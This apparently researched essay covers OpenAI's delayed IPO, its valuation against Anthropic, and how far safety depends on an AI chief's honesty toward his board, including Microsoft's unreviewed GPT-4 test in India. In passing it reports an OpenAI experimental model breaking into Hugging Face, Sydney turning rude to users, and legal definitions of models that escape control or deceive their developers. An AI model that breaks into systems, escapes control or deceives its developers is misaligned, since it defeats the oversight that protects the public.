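When The New Yorker's article appeared, OpenAI was preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. By December it had postponed the IPO to 2027. A chief executive's candour matters a great deal in an IPO because most buyers never meet him and must rely on what the company has written.

### What OpenAI would have to tell investors

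To sell shares to the American public, a company files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. The company must describe its business, finances, managers and main risks. It must also include any other material fact that readers need to avoid being misled. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors sign the form. If it contains a material falsehood or omission, buyers of the shares can sue the company, everyone who signed, every director and the banks that sold the shares, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has few defences, but the individuals and the banks can avoid liability if they investigated with reasonable care and had good grounds to believe the form was accurate. A director who knew that an earlier board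 had called Altman "not consistently candid" would find it harder to argue that it was reasonable to rely on his word alone.

Federal rules require companies to disclose their managers' work history and certain legal and financial problems, such as criminal convictions and bankruptcies, but don't specifically require them to disclose that a board dismissed a manager. OpenAI would probably have to discuss Altman's 2023 firing anyway. Companies that depend heavily on one person normally warn investors that the person might leave, and American courts have held that a company can mislead people by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to warn that it might lose Altman without mentioning that it lost him once before and that nearly every employee threatened to follow him.

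It is harder to write a warning about the opposite risk, that Altman will stay and mislead his own board. OpenAI's lawyers would more likely warn that lawsuits, inquiries and press reports about the chief executive could hurt the company's reputation and distract its managers. The state attorneys general who wrote to the SEC in May wanted far more specific disclosures. Outsiders cannot yet see how OpenAI worded the risk, because a company may keep its draft confidential until fifteen days before it starts pitching the shares to investors.

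### Friar's doubts

On Sunday 5 April, the day before the article came out, The Information reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had told colleagues the company might not be ready to go public in 2026. Altman wanted to sell shares as early as the fourth quarter. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans*, which summarizes the report, OpenAI expected to spend more than $200 billion before generating cash. Friar was worried about the company's commitments to buy computing power, which were part of about $600 billion in planned spending over five years.

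The report also described friction between Altman and Friar. Sources said he had left her out of conversations with investors and meetings about important financial decisions. Since the previous year she had reported to Fidji Simo instead of Altman, which is unusual for a finance chief before an IPO because she would have to sign the registration statement and answer for the numbers in it.

In a joint statement to The Information, Altman and Friar said they were "fully aligned" on the importance of computing power and had both been involved in "every consequential compute decision" for more than a year. This addressed part of the report, but they did not say that Friar had attended the investor meetings or that she thought OpenAI would be ready in 2026.

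In his column on the two articles, Martin Peers of The Information doubted that Altman and Friar could credibly stand in front of investors together. He thought Friar looked vulnerable to replacement.

The Wall Street Journal published its own figures the same Sunday. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on computing for AI research in 2028 and to burn through $85 billion that year, even after nearly doubling its sales. It expected a small operating profit in 2026 before the cost of training new models, but with that cost included, it did not expect to break even until the 2030s. These forecasts gave investors reason to hesitate, apart from any concerns about Altman's character.

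On 27 April Altman and Friar issued another joint statement, calling reports of friction over computing costs "ridiculous". The next day, in *OpenAI*, an analyst's note for the financial data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) moved the realistic date for an IPO from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the middle or end of 2027. He wrote that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets after losing business customers and programmers to Anthropic. The company was taking in about $2 billion a month but had promised more than $1.15 trillion to suppliers of chips and data centers. A contract with Oracle required $60 billion a year from 2027, while OpenAI's estimated net revenue for that year was $53 billion.

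The contracts listed in the note add up to about $1.25 trillion. The difference from Rolfes's total seems to be a $100 billion expansion of OpenAI's agreement with Amazon, which he mentions separately. His total is much larger than the $600 billion of planned spending, probably because some of the contracts run longer than five years.

Rolfes thought the joint denial was more revealing than the missed targets. He argued that healthy companies don't need to announce that their leaders agree, and that when executives call a report "ridiculous" it is usually close to accurate. This is unfair to the two executives, since he could also have read silence as confirmation. But he was right that it was sensible for a finance chief to ask, as Friar reportedly did, whether OpenAI could pay for its contracts if growth did not pick up again.

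### From the filing to the postponement

OpenAI won the Musk trial on 18 May and announced its filing on 8 June. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), the company said it expected the news to leak and so was "just announcing it". It had not decided when to sell shares, and said it might take a while because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". The announcement is only two paragraphs long because OpenAI made it under an SEC rule that lets a company mention a planned sale before registering it, as long as the notice contains very little else.

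Investors had last valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Anthropic, which had filed a week earlier, was valued at $965 billion after a $65 billion funding round, according to the news report *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic*.

Before the end of June, the plan for a 2026 sale was in doubt. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, summarized reports by Bloomberg and others that OpenAI was considering a listing as late as 2027. Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier sale at a lower price because he wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. Shares in SoftBank, which expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell as much as 13 per cent. In April, Altman had wanted to move quickly despite Friar's doubts. If these reports are right, he had since come to favour a later date,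 though for a different reason from hers.

On 19 August, Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting, adds that she called the IPO "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March gave it flexibility. She also told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first. Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue and made a small operating profit, while OpenAI's losses had widened sharply.

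On 12 September, Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026. He said OpenAI wanted to put AI safety and alignment first, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026). *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) reports that Amodei had recently called on AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models, and that Altman and Musk had both backed him.

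Within a week, OpenAI was discussing a new private sale of shares. The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* reported early talks at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, and suggested that few people had expected an IPO in 2026 anyway. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors had offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion.

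A private sale postpones the disclosures that the attorneys general asked for. Private buyers can sue for fraud, but the company doesn't have to publish a registration statement and can choose which investors see its accounts. Large funds can demand information as a condition of investing, but the public and the pension funds that would later buy through an index cannot.

### The private round and Anthropic's listing

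OpenAI set out to raise about $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*, citing Reuters, reported in October that the company was hurrying to finish before Anthropic went public, so that investors could not compare it directly with Anthropic's published accounts. OpenAI said its annualized revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) had reached $50 billion after the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, which was a strong argument for its price. Even so, by 25 October it had cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that people familiar with the round called it an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO.

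Some investors were also nervous about the market as a whole. In October, Free Press Journal mentioned choppy markets and a stalled IPO pipeline. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported worries about volatile markets, a possible AI bubble, and growing public unease about AI's risks.

On 4 November, Brockman told a conference in California that OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027. He also said most of its revenue now came from business customers, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). On 6 November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the first part of the private round.

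Anthropic went public on 19 November despite these worries and a market sell-off. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The previous record was $75 billion, raised by Musk's rocket company SpaceX in June. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares ended their first day at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion.

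This success helped OpenAI less than it might have. At $83 a share, buyers had valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion first expected. On 1 December the Financial Times reported that this lower valuation made it harder for OpenAI to justify its own. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) is the fullest summary of that report. OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, still had only $11 billion, and had given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser said that no wealthy clients were interested and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

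OpenAI answered that its annualized revenue had grown by more than 70 per cent in the third quarter and that it expected revenue to rise from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. If it meets that forecast, it could pay for the Oracle contract that looked unaffordable in April, but not for all its other contracts as well. The company now expects to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

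### Why OpenAI put off the sale

OpenAI has ended the year with roughly the timetable Friar reportedly favoured before the article was published. This is the best reason to think the article did not cause the delay. Her doubts were about money and readiness, and so were the reasons analysts and investors gave later. Rolfes predicted a 2027 listing based on the company's contracts and missed revenue targets. In August, according to CNBC, investors wanted a clearer view of OpenAI's finances before it listed. In December, The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that investors were most concerned about the valuation, and then about OpenAI's ability to raise cash.

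OpenAI could, however, afford to wait for a better price, because it had raised $122 billion in March. Altman's reported target of $1 trillion suggests that he was bargaining, at least in June. But in September private investors offered more than that, and OpenAI still did not go public. Either he had raised his price or something besides price was holding the company back, though private offers are also an uncertain guide to what the stock market would pay.

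Musk's lawsuit probably affected when OpenAI filed, which was soon after the verdict. Selling shares would have been very awkward while a judge might still undo the company's conversion or remove Altman. But the lawsuit can't explain a postponement four months after OpenAI had won, and neither Friar nor Altman is reported to have given it as a reason. OpenAI would still have to disclose Musk's planned appeal.

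Altman publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying the share sale, but that concern at most made an already likely delay certain. In June, Bloomberg had reported a possible delay, and Friar told staff to expect 2027 more than three weeks before Altman's statement. According to Dina's summary, CNBC's account of Friar's remarks concerns growth, funding and competition. Altman's reason may still have been sincere. In July, one of OpenAI's experimental models had broken into Hugging Face, and public shareholders might well object if the company slowed its research to prevent a similar incident. OpenAI had also said in June that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

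The reason Altman gave also bears on the question in the magazine's headline. If OpenAI had already put off the sale for financial reasons, he left out a large part of the explanation and kept the part that reflected best on him, a habit his critics would recognise. But chief executives rarely announce that their companies' finances aren't ready, and OpenAI had at least acknowledged "a complicated set of tradeoffs" in its June announcement.

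The November sell-off could not have caused the September postponement. It may have made the private round harder to complete, but Anthropic's shares still rose, as Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported. Investors were willing to put more than $80 billion into an AI company in November, so the market alone does not explain OpenAI's trouble raising a quarter of that.

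### Whether investors priced in doubts about Altman

An "Altman discount", a lower price that investors demand because they don't trust Altman, would most likely appear in the gap between OpenAI's valuation and Anthropic's. In June, OpenAI's most recent valuation was about 88 per cent of Anthropic's. In November, its target valuation was about 83 per cent of Anthropic's at the offering price, and about 71 per cent of Anthropic's after a day of trading. OpenAI had trouble finding buyers even at this lower valuation relative to Anthropic.

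OpenAI's losses alone could explain this. According to Faisal, its operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, counting the shares it gave to staff, which was roughly 24 times Anthropic's loss of about $567 million. Even a buyer who trusted Altman completely would want a lower price because of losses that large.

The valuations are also evidence against the idea that the article frightened investors away. Investors in the first part of the private round valued the company about 47 per cent higher than investors had in March, a week before publication. They might have valued it even higher under another chief executive, but there is no way to know.

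PitchBook's rating comes closest to measuring doubts about how OpenAI is run. In March, before the article appeared, PitchBook gave OpenAI 3 out of 10 for what it calls governance optionality, the company's lowest score in five categories. In April, Rolfes expected the dispute between Altman and Friar to put further pressure on the score, and his note does not mention The New Yorker. Peers did connect the article with the IPO, but he did so in an opinion column published the same day, and his opening argument quoted no investor.

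OpenAI has no public share price, so a researcher can't gauge investors' reaction by how its shares moved on the day of publication. SoftBank's share price is a weak substitute because SoftBank owns many other assets. The Information's report on Friar had also appeared only the day before, so it would be hard to tell which story had moved the price.

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that investors valued OpenAI lower because they doubted Altman's honesty, but some may have done so without saying it publicly. People who own shares in a private company have little to gain by telling a newspaper that its chief executive is untrustworthy, and those who stayed out of the round may have said only that the valuation was too high. Doubts about Altman could also make investors less willing to believe a forecast of $105 billion in revenue, in which case a lower price would seem to reflect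 doubts about the forecast.

### Staff, money and users

Altman kept his job, and Friar was still finance chief when she spoke to staff in August, despite the shake-up Peers had expected. Several other executives did leave, and Dina reported that the departures had made some investors nervous. Distrust of Altman could harm the company by driving executives away, as it did when Amodei and Sutskever left. But executives also leave because of illness, exhaustion or better offers, and nobody has publicly linked these departures to the article.

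OpenAI's difficulty in reaching even a reduced target of $20 billion is better evidence of weak demand than the gap between the $11 billion raised by November and the earlier $122 billion round. OpenAI announced the earlier round on 31 March, so the article could not have affected it, and a company that has just raised so much will naturally find fewer investors with money left to invest. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) attributes both cuts to the target to limited interest from investors.

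Users seem not to have minded. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users at its developer conference in September. Altman had said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million, so the number grew by about half in a year if both figures cover the same products. Faisal reports that nearly 100 million of the 1.2 billion pay. OpenAI gave the Financial Times the same total in December, so growth may have slowed, or the company may not have updated the number.

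These figures rule out a mass boycott but are weak evidence of whether the public trusts Altman. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe can judge the answer without believing anything Altman says, and can stop using it at any time. Investors who commit money for years based on his forecasts have much more to lose if he proves unreliable, and so do employees who join because of a promise about safety research.

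## Does the honesty of an AI company's chief matter for safety?

Investors who distrust Altman can offer less for OpenAI's shares or decline to buy any. Other people have no such protection, because a dangerous AI model could harm them even if they never used it. Altman's honesty therefore matters more to them than to investors, if safety depends on the honesty of the person in charge.

Gary Marcus argued on the day the article appeared that it does. Marcus asked readers to imagine an OpenAI model that could help someone carry out a huge biological or cyber attack, and whether they would want Altman "deciding, unilaterally" to release it. He wants outsiders to review such decisions. Other critics have made further parts of the argument, and together they come to this:

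1. A few executives decide whether to release AI models that could do great harm.
2. Outsiders cannot check those decisions in time to change them.
3. The directors and regulators who could overrule an executive depend largely on what the executive tells them.
4. An executive who misleads them can therefore release a model that they would have stopped.

In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, Robert Wright (2026) supports the point about the few executives with an example from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company held back Claude Mythos, a model that had found security holes in every major operating system and browser, and shared it with firms such as Apple and Google so they could repair the holes. The investor Brad Gerstner praised Anthropic for doing this without government help and said, "We have plenty of government regulations." Wright objected that Gerstner would leave the next such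 decision to whoever happened to run the company that built the model. He also noted that Gerstner's firm has billions of dollars invested in Anthropic and OpenAI.

The point about directors comes from two of the board members who fired Altman in 2023. Helen Toner said in a podcast interview, covered by Fortune (2024), that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, making them almost impossible to judge. Tasha McCauley told the jury in the Musk trial that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as Piedmont Exedra reported. She had been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's nonprofit structure when she joined, but it only worked if the company's leaders kept the directors informed.

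Sutskever objected more broadly that Altman's conduct made OpenAI the wrong environment for creating a safe AGI, whatever the board knew. Most safety work happens long before a decision reaches the board, and engineers who suspect that their chief executive misreports approvals may stop taking them seriously. McCauley testified that the board had heard of other people at OpenAI "copying" Altman's dishonesty, though this was hearsay.

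In 2023, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that Altman's firing had nothing to do with the company's safety practices, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Emmett Shear, briefly the interim chief executive, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* also rejects the popular story that the board panicked about AI. Shear's statement is compatible with Toner's, because directors can agree with a chief executive about how much safety is enough and still object that he misdescribes what the company does. Lightcap's statement is harder to reconcile with Toner's, but he worked for Altman and was trying to calm the staff.

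### Whether good rules would make character irrelevant

Some critics of OpenAI think the attention to Altman's personality is a mistake. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post wrote that the real lesson was about governance, since each limit on Altman had held only until it would have stopped him. On this view, people should stop looking for a trustworthy chief executive and write rules under which an untrustworthy one could do little damage. Rules also outlast whoever is in charge, and nobody has a reliable way to test an executive's honesty in advance.

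A board cannot act on what it is not told. Mira Murati testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety panel. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Altman told the jury that he disagreed with the former colleagues who had accused him of lying. If Murati is right, OpenAI already had the necessary rule, and it failed because Altman invented an exception.

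Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, about what was apparently the same episode. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was judging a hypothetical case. Still, his answer is hard to dispute, because a director who overlooks a false report when nothing went wrong will have no way of knowing when the next one matters.

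Better rules could still have made Altman's word less important. If the rules had let only the lawyers grant an exemption, and had required them to send it to the panel in writing, Murati would not have needed to rely on him. Similarly, Toner's request for the paperwork on GPT-4 showed that the panel had approved only one of the three additions that Altman had described as approved, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. A chief's character matters less when directors get their information from several people, but the directors first need a reason to ask.

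### Whether AI executives deserve a stricter standard

Altman's remark that "a lot of businesses" affect society suggests a different reply, that people should judge the head of an AI company as they would any other executive. Drug companies, airlines and banks can also ruin or end lives, but the public does not expect their leaders to be saints.

Other industries are a poor argument for leniency, because treating Altman like their executives would mean more formal checks on his honesty than he now faces at a private company. A drug company must show a regulator its trial results before it can sell a medicine. British regulators must approve a bank's senior managers, and they assess honesty when they do. The chief executive of an American public company must certify its accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. After an IPO, Altman would have to certify OpenAI's finances,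 but not its safety tests.

### Altman's results and his staff's support

Altman's defenders can point to a product with more than a billion weekly users and to the letter that nearly every employee signed in 2023 to bring him back. The user count is evidence that he is good at building a company. It isn't evidence of safety, because OpenAI's models haven't been dangerous enough for long enough to test its caution. For most of the company's history, a careless release could do only fairly limited harm.

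Employees' support is better evidence, because they see more than customers do. But for years OpenAI made it expensive for former employees to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". In a New York Times story, he described refusing to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, even though he risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned.

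OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's shares and would release former staff from these agreements. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about them. Kokotajlo and others then published an open letter asking AI companies to let employees raise concerns in public. Several current OpenAI employees endorsed it anonymously because, Kokotajlo said, they feared retaliation. OpenAI responded that it had an anonymous hotline. Because of the agreements, the silence of people who left before 2024 is weak evidence that they approved of Altman, though this is no reason to doubt current employees who speak well of him.

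### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft's release of an early OpenAI model in India in 2022 is the best-documented safety matter that Altman reportedly kept from the board. Nobody is known to have been hurt, but the case shows fairly well how much depended on each of the several people who could have stopped the release or reported it.

Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that it had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI to review the most capable models before their first release. The board's processes dated from 2021. This review panel was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Staff prepared documents for the panel on how they had measured and reduced a model's risks.

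In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes The New Yorker's account, the users did not know they were talking to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice and without the panel's clearance.

In November 2022 a user called Gupta complained to Microsoft that its chatbot, Sydney, "became rude" when compared to a robot named Sofia. Fortune (2023) asked Microsoft about the exchange but got no comment. Futurism's *Beta Busted* credits Marcus with noticing that testers in India had reported such behaviour more than two months before Bing's chatbot reached Western users. Gupta may not have been talking to GPT-4, because Microsoft had also used the name Sydney for older systems.

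Microsoft's public statements made the test harder to discover. In 2023 the company told Futurism that Sydney had been based on "earlier models", and told Semafor that testing in India had begun in late 2020. Both statements may be accurate about the early versions, but neither suggested that GPT-4 was involved. When Kokotajlo described the test to the New York Times in June 2024, Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the company had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

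The denial worked for a while. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers that the whistleblowers' allegations would probably disappoint them, because Microsoft had denied Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times. That was reasonable for a journalist without access to either company's records. It also illustrates the claim that outsiders cannot check these decisions in time, since the test was already well over a year old.

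#### Who knew, and what they could have done

Microsoft's Bing team could have prevented the problem most easily, by waiting for the review. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, later defended testing on the public by saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* criticizes this approach and argues that companies should keep such products in the lab until they are safe. Mehdi is right that some faults appear only with real users, but that doesn't justify skipping a review the company had promised.

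Some of OpenAI's staff knew about the test and disliked it. In Altman's favour, the company was apparently more careful than Microsoft. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report of a similar warning about the wider launch. Employees could have told OpenAI's directors formally, but McCauley reportedly heard of the test only because an employee took her aside.

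The safety panel could have insisted that Microsoft stop until the panel had reviewed the model. Kokotajlo said he had been told that the panel found out from reports of Bing behaving strangely and then did nothing to prevent a broader release. His account is secondhand, and Shaw said that a predecessor of the panel had reviewed and approved GPT-4 before Microsoft released it in early 2023. Even if Shaw is right, the approval came after Indian users had used the model.

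Altman's responsibility depends on when he learned of Microsoft's test. According to both The New Yorker and the summary of Keach Hagey's book, he did not tell the directors about it. Windows Central describes an earlier Wall Street Journal article in which Hagey reported that the test was a major breach. None of this establishes that Altman knew of the test when he briefed the board. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft had not disclosed the release to OpenAI's leadership, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it, unless the advice came from junior staff or concerned an earlier plan.

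If Altman did know about India, he could have told the directors in one sentence. He could say that the mistake was small and was Microsoft's, but he was already discussing the safety panel with the directors that same winter, when he told them it had approved the three additions to GPT-4. A director who heard that and did not hear about India would have believed that the panel was working.

The directors could also have done more to inform themselves. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz recalls testing GPT-4 for the company before its release and then approaching the board. He found that the board had not tried the model and did not know how easily users could get around its safeguards. If the directors had used GPT-4, they could at least have compared Altman's briefings with their own impressions.

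It is unclear how much would have changed if OpenAI's directors had known about the test in India. They could not give Microsoft orders, but they could have pressed for a full review before the public launch in February 2023, when Microsoft's chatbot Sydney alarmed users around the world and Microsoft had to limit the length of its conversations. Mowshowitz thinks the Indian test did permanent damage by putting Sydney into the text that companies use to train later models. The public launch probably added far more of that text, because so many more people wrote about it.

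### What present laws would have revealed

A company that repeated the Indian test today would face laws that did not exist in 2022, but most of them deal with disasters rather than skipped reviews.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries after a model is stolen or escapes control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The law covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that, though the newest models are much larger.

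SB 53 would be more useful against a false account of the test. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making materially misleading statements about whether they are doing so. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, except for models they share mainly for evaluation. A company would no doubt argue that a trial on unsuspecting customers qualified for that exception. Another gap is that these duties fall on the company that trained the model, but Microsoft released it in India.

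SB 53's rules on employee reporting are the part of the law most likely to have helped McCauley. Large developers must give staff who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers or violations of the law. The company must share these reports with its directors and officers at least every three months, excluding anyone a report accuses. Staff can also go to the state's attorney general. An employee who knew about India could have reported it anonymously instead of catching a director in a corridor, and Altman could not have blocked the report by saying nothing. But employees still have to be willing to report, and the rules cover a missed review only if they believe it broke the law or created a serious danger.

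New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline doesn't affect events that companies aren't required to report.

Illinois will probably do better from 2028, when large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. By comparing the dates of a company's releases and reviews, an auditor could find a missing review without anyone having to admit it. But the audit might come up to a year late, and it would check the company against a framework the company wrote, so a developer could avoid the problem by promising fewer reviews.

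In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The definition covers death, grave damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. GPT-4 would probably have been large enough for this rule to apply, because the European threshold is a tenth of California's. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It could use these powers to uncover a skipped review, but only if it had some reason to ask. A trial confined to India might fall outside its authority until the company sold the model in Europe.

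None of these laws specifically punishes a chief executive for misleading his own board about a model. Company law already requires executives to be honest with their directors, but directors usually have to enforce that duty themselves, and when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, he returned within a week. Klonick ended her interview with Farrow and Marantz by asking whether any of the legal issues in their article could correct OpenAI's course. The new laws give employees and auditors more power to tell directors the truth about safety reviews, but they don't help directors act on it.

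### Promises a company can rewrite

The public could also judge OpenAI's leaders by the company's own promises. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to minimize conflicts of interest that could compromise its mission. It also promised, in the merge-and-assist clause, to help a rival that was close to AGI. A typical trigger would be that the rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

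The promise to help a rival was always weak, because OpenAI would decide which rivals shared its values and how near they were, and it left the details to future agreements. Farrow and Marantz suggested, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that the time to keep it had arguably come in June 2025, when Altman wrote of superintelligence that "the takeoff has started". Their argument is strained, because the promise applied when a rival was about to get there first, and Altman was describing progress in general. But it is hard to think of any event that would have forced OpenAI to admit that the time had come.

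On 26 April 2026, twenty days after the article appeared, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not repeat the charter's promises to help a rival and about conflicts of interest. As the closest replacement, Altman writes that he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is better than the old promise in one respect, since OpenAI could pause even when no rival was ahead. But Altman only expects this to happen, whereas OpenAI wrote "we commit" in the charter.

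Euronews (2026) contrasted the charter's statement that OpenAI's primary duty was to humanity with the new principles' emphasis on society learning to deal with each new level of AI. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course-correct* described the principles as softer than earlier statements and as giving OpenAI more room to manoeuvre. That is true, although the charter also left plenty of room.

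Altman also wrote that "we will be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Readers can already check this promise against the document itself, which falls short of it. Altman does not mention the charter, say whether this document replaces it, or explain why two important promises are missing. The charter is still on OpenAI's website, so the company may consider both documents to be in force, but readers have to guess.

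OpenAI has rewritten its mission several times. The programmer Simon Willison compared the yearly versions and found that OpenAI dropped a line about openly sharing its plans in 2018 and cut "as a whole" from "benefit humanity as a whole" in 2020. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) also covers the removal of "safely". Outsiders could trace these edits because American charities' tax returns are public. California now has a stronger requirement for safety frameworks. A large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but no such rule covers a charter or a list of principles.

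Changing a promise openly isn't dishonest, and OpenAI knows far more about AI than it did when it published its charter in 2018. But the change can still wrong people who relied on the original promise, such as a researcher who took a lower salary because of the charter.

### Musk, Amodei and the same test

The argument about Altman concerns his job, so it applies to anyone who runs a leading AI company. Musk presented himself in court as a defender of AI safety and OpenAI as consumed by profit. OpenAI answered that he had been content with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later, Axios concluded from the testimony that it was hard for any AI leader to claim the moral high ground.

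Amodei has a better reputation for caution than Altman, and Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos supports it. Wright was still not fully confident that either man would show enough restraint in the following months, because releasing a powerful model first could bring in a great deal of money and hurt a bitter rival. Such competition would tempt even an honest executive, but an honest one would tell the directors about the temptation, and they could then block the release.

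The evidence about the three men is not equal, however. Several of Altman's former colleagues have described his conduct under oath, and Sutskever and Amodei both put their complaints in writing while they worked with him. Nobody has published anything comparable about Amodei, which may mean that he is more truthful or only that his colleagues have not fallen out with him. Mythos at least allowed a partial check, because Apple, Google and the other companies that received it could verify whether the security holes were real, though not whether Anthropic had told them about everything else the model could do.
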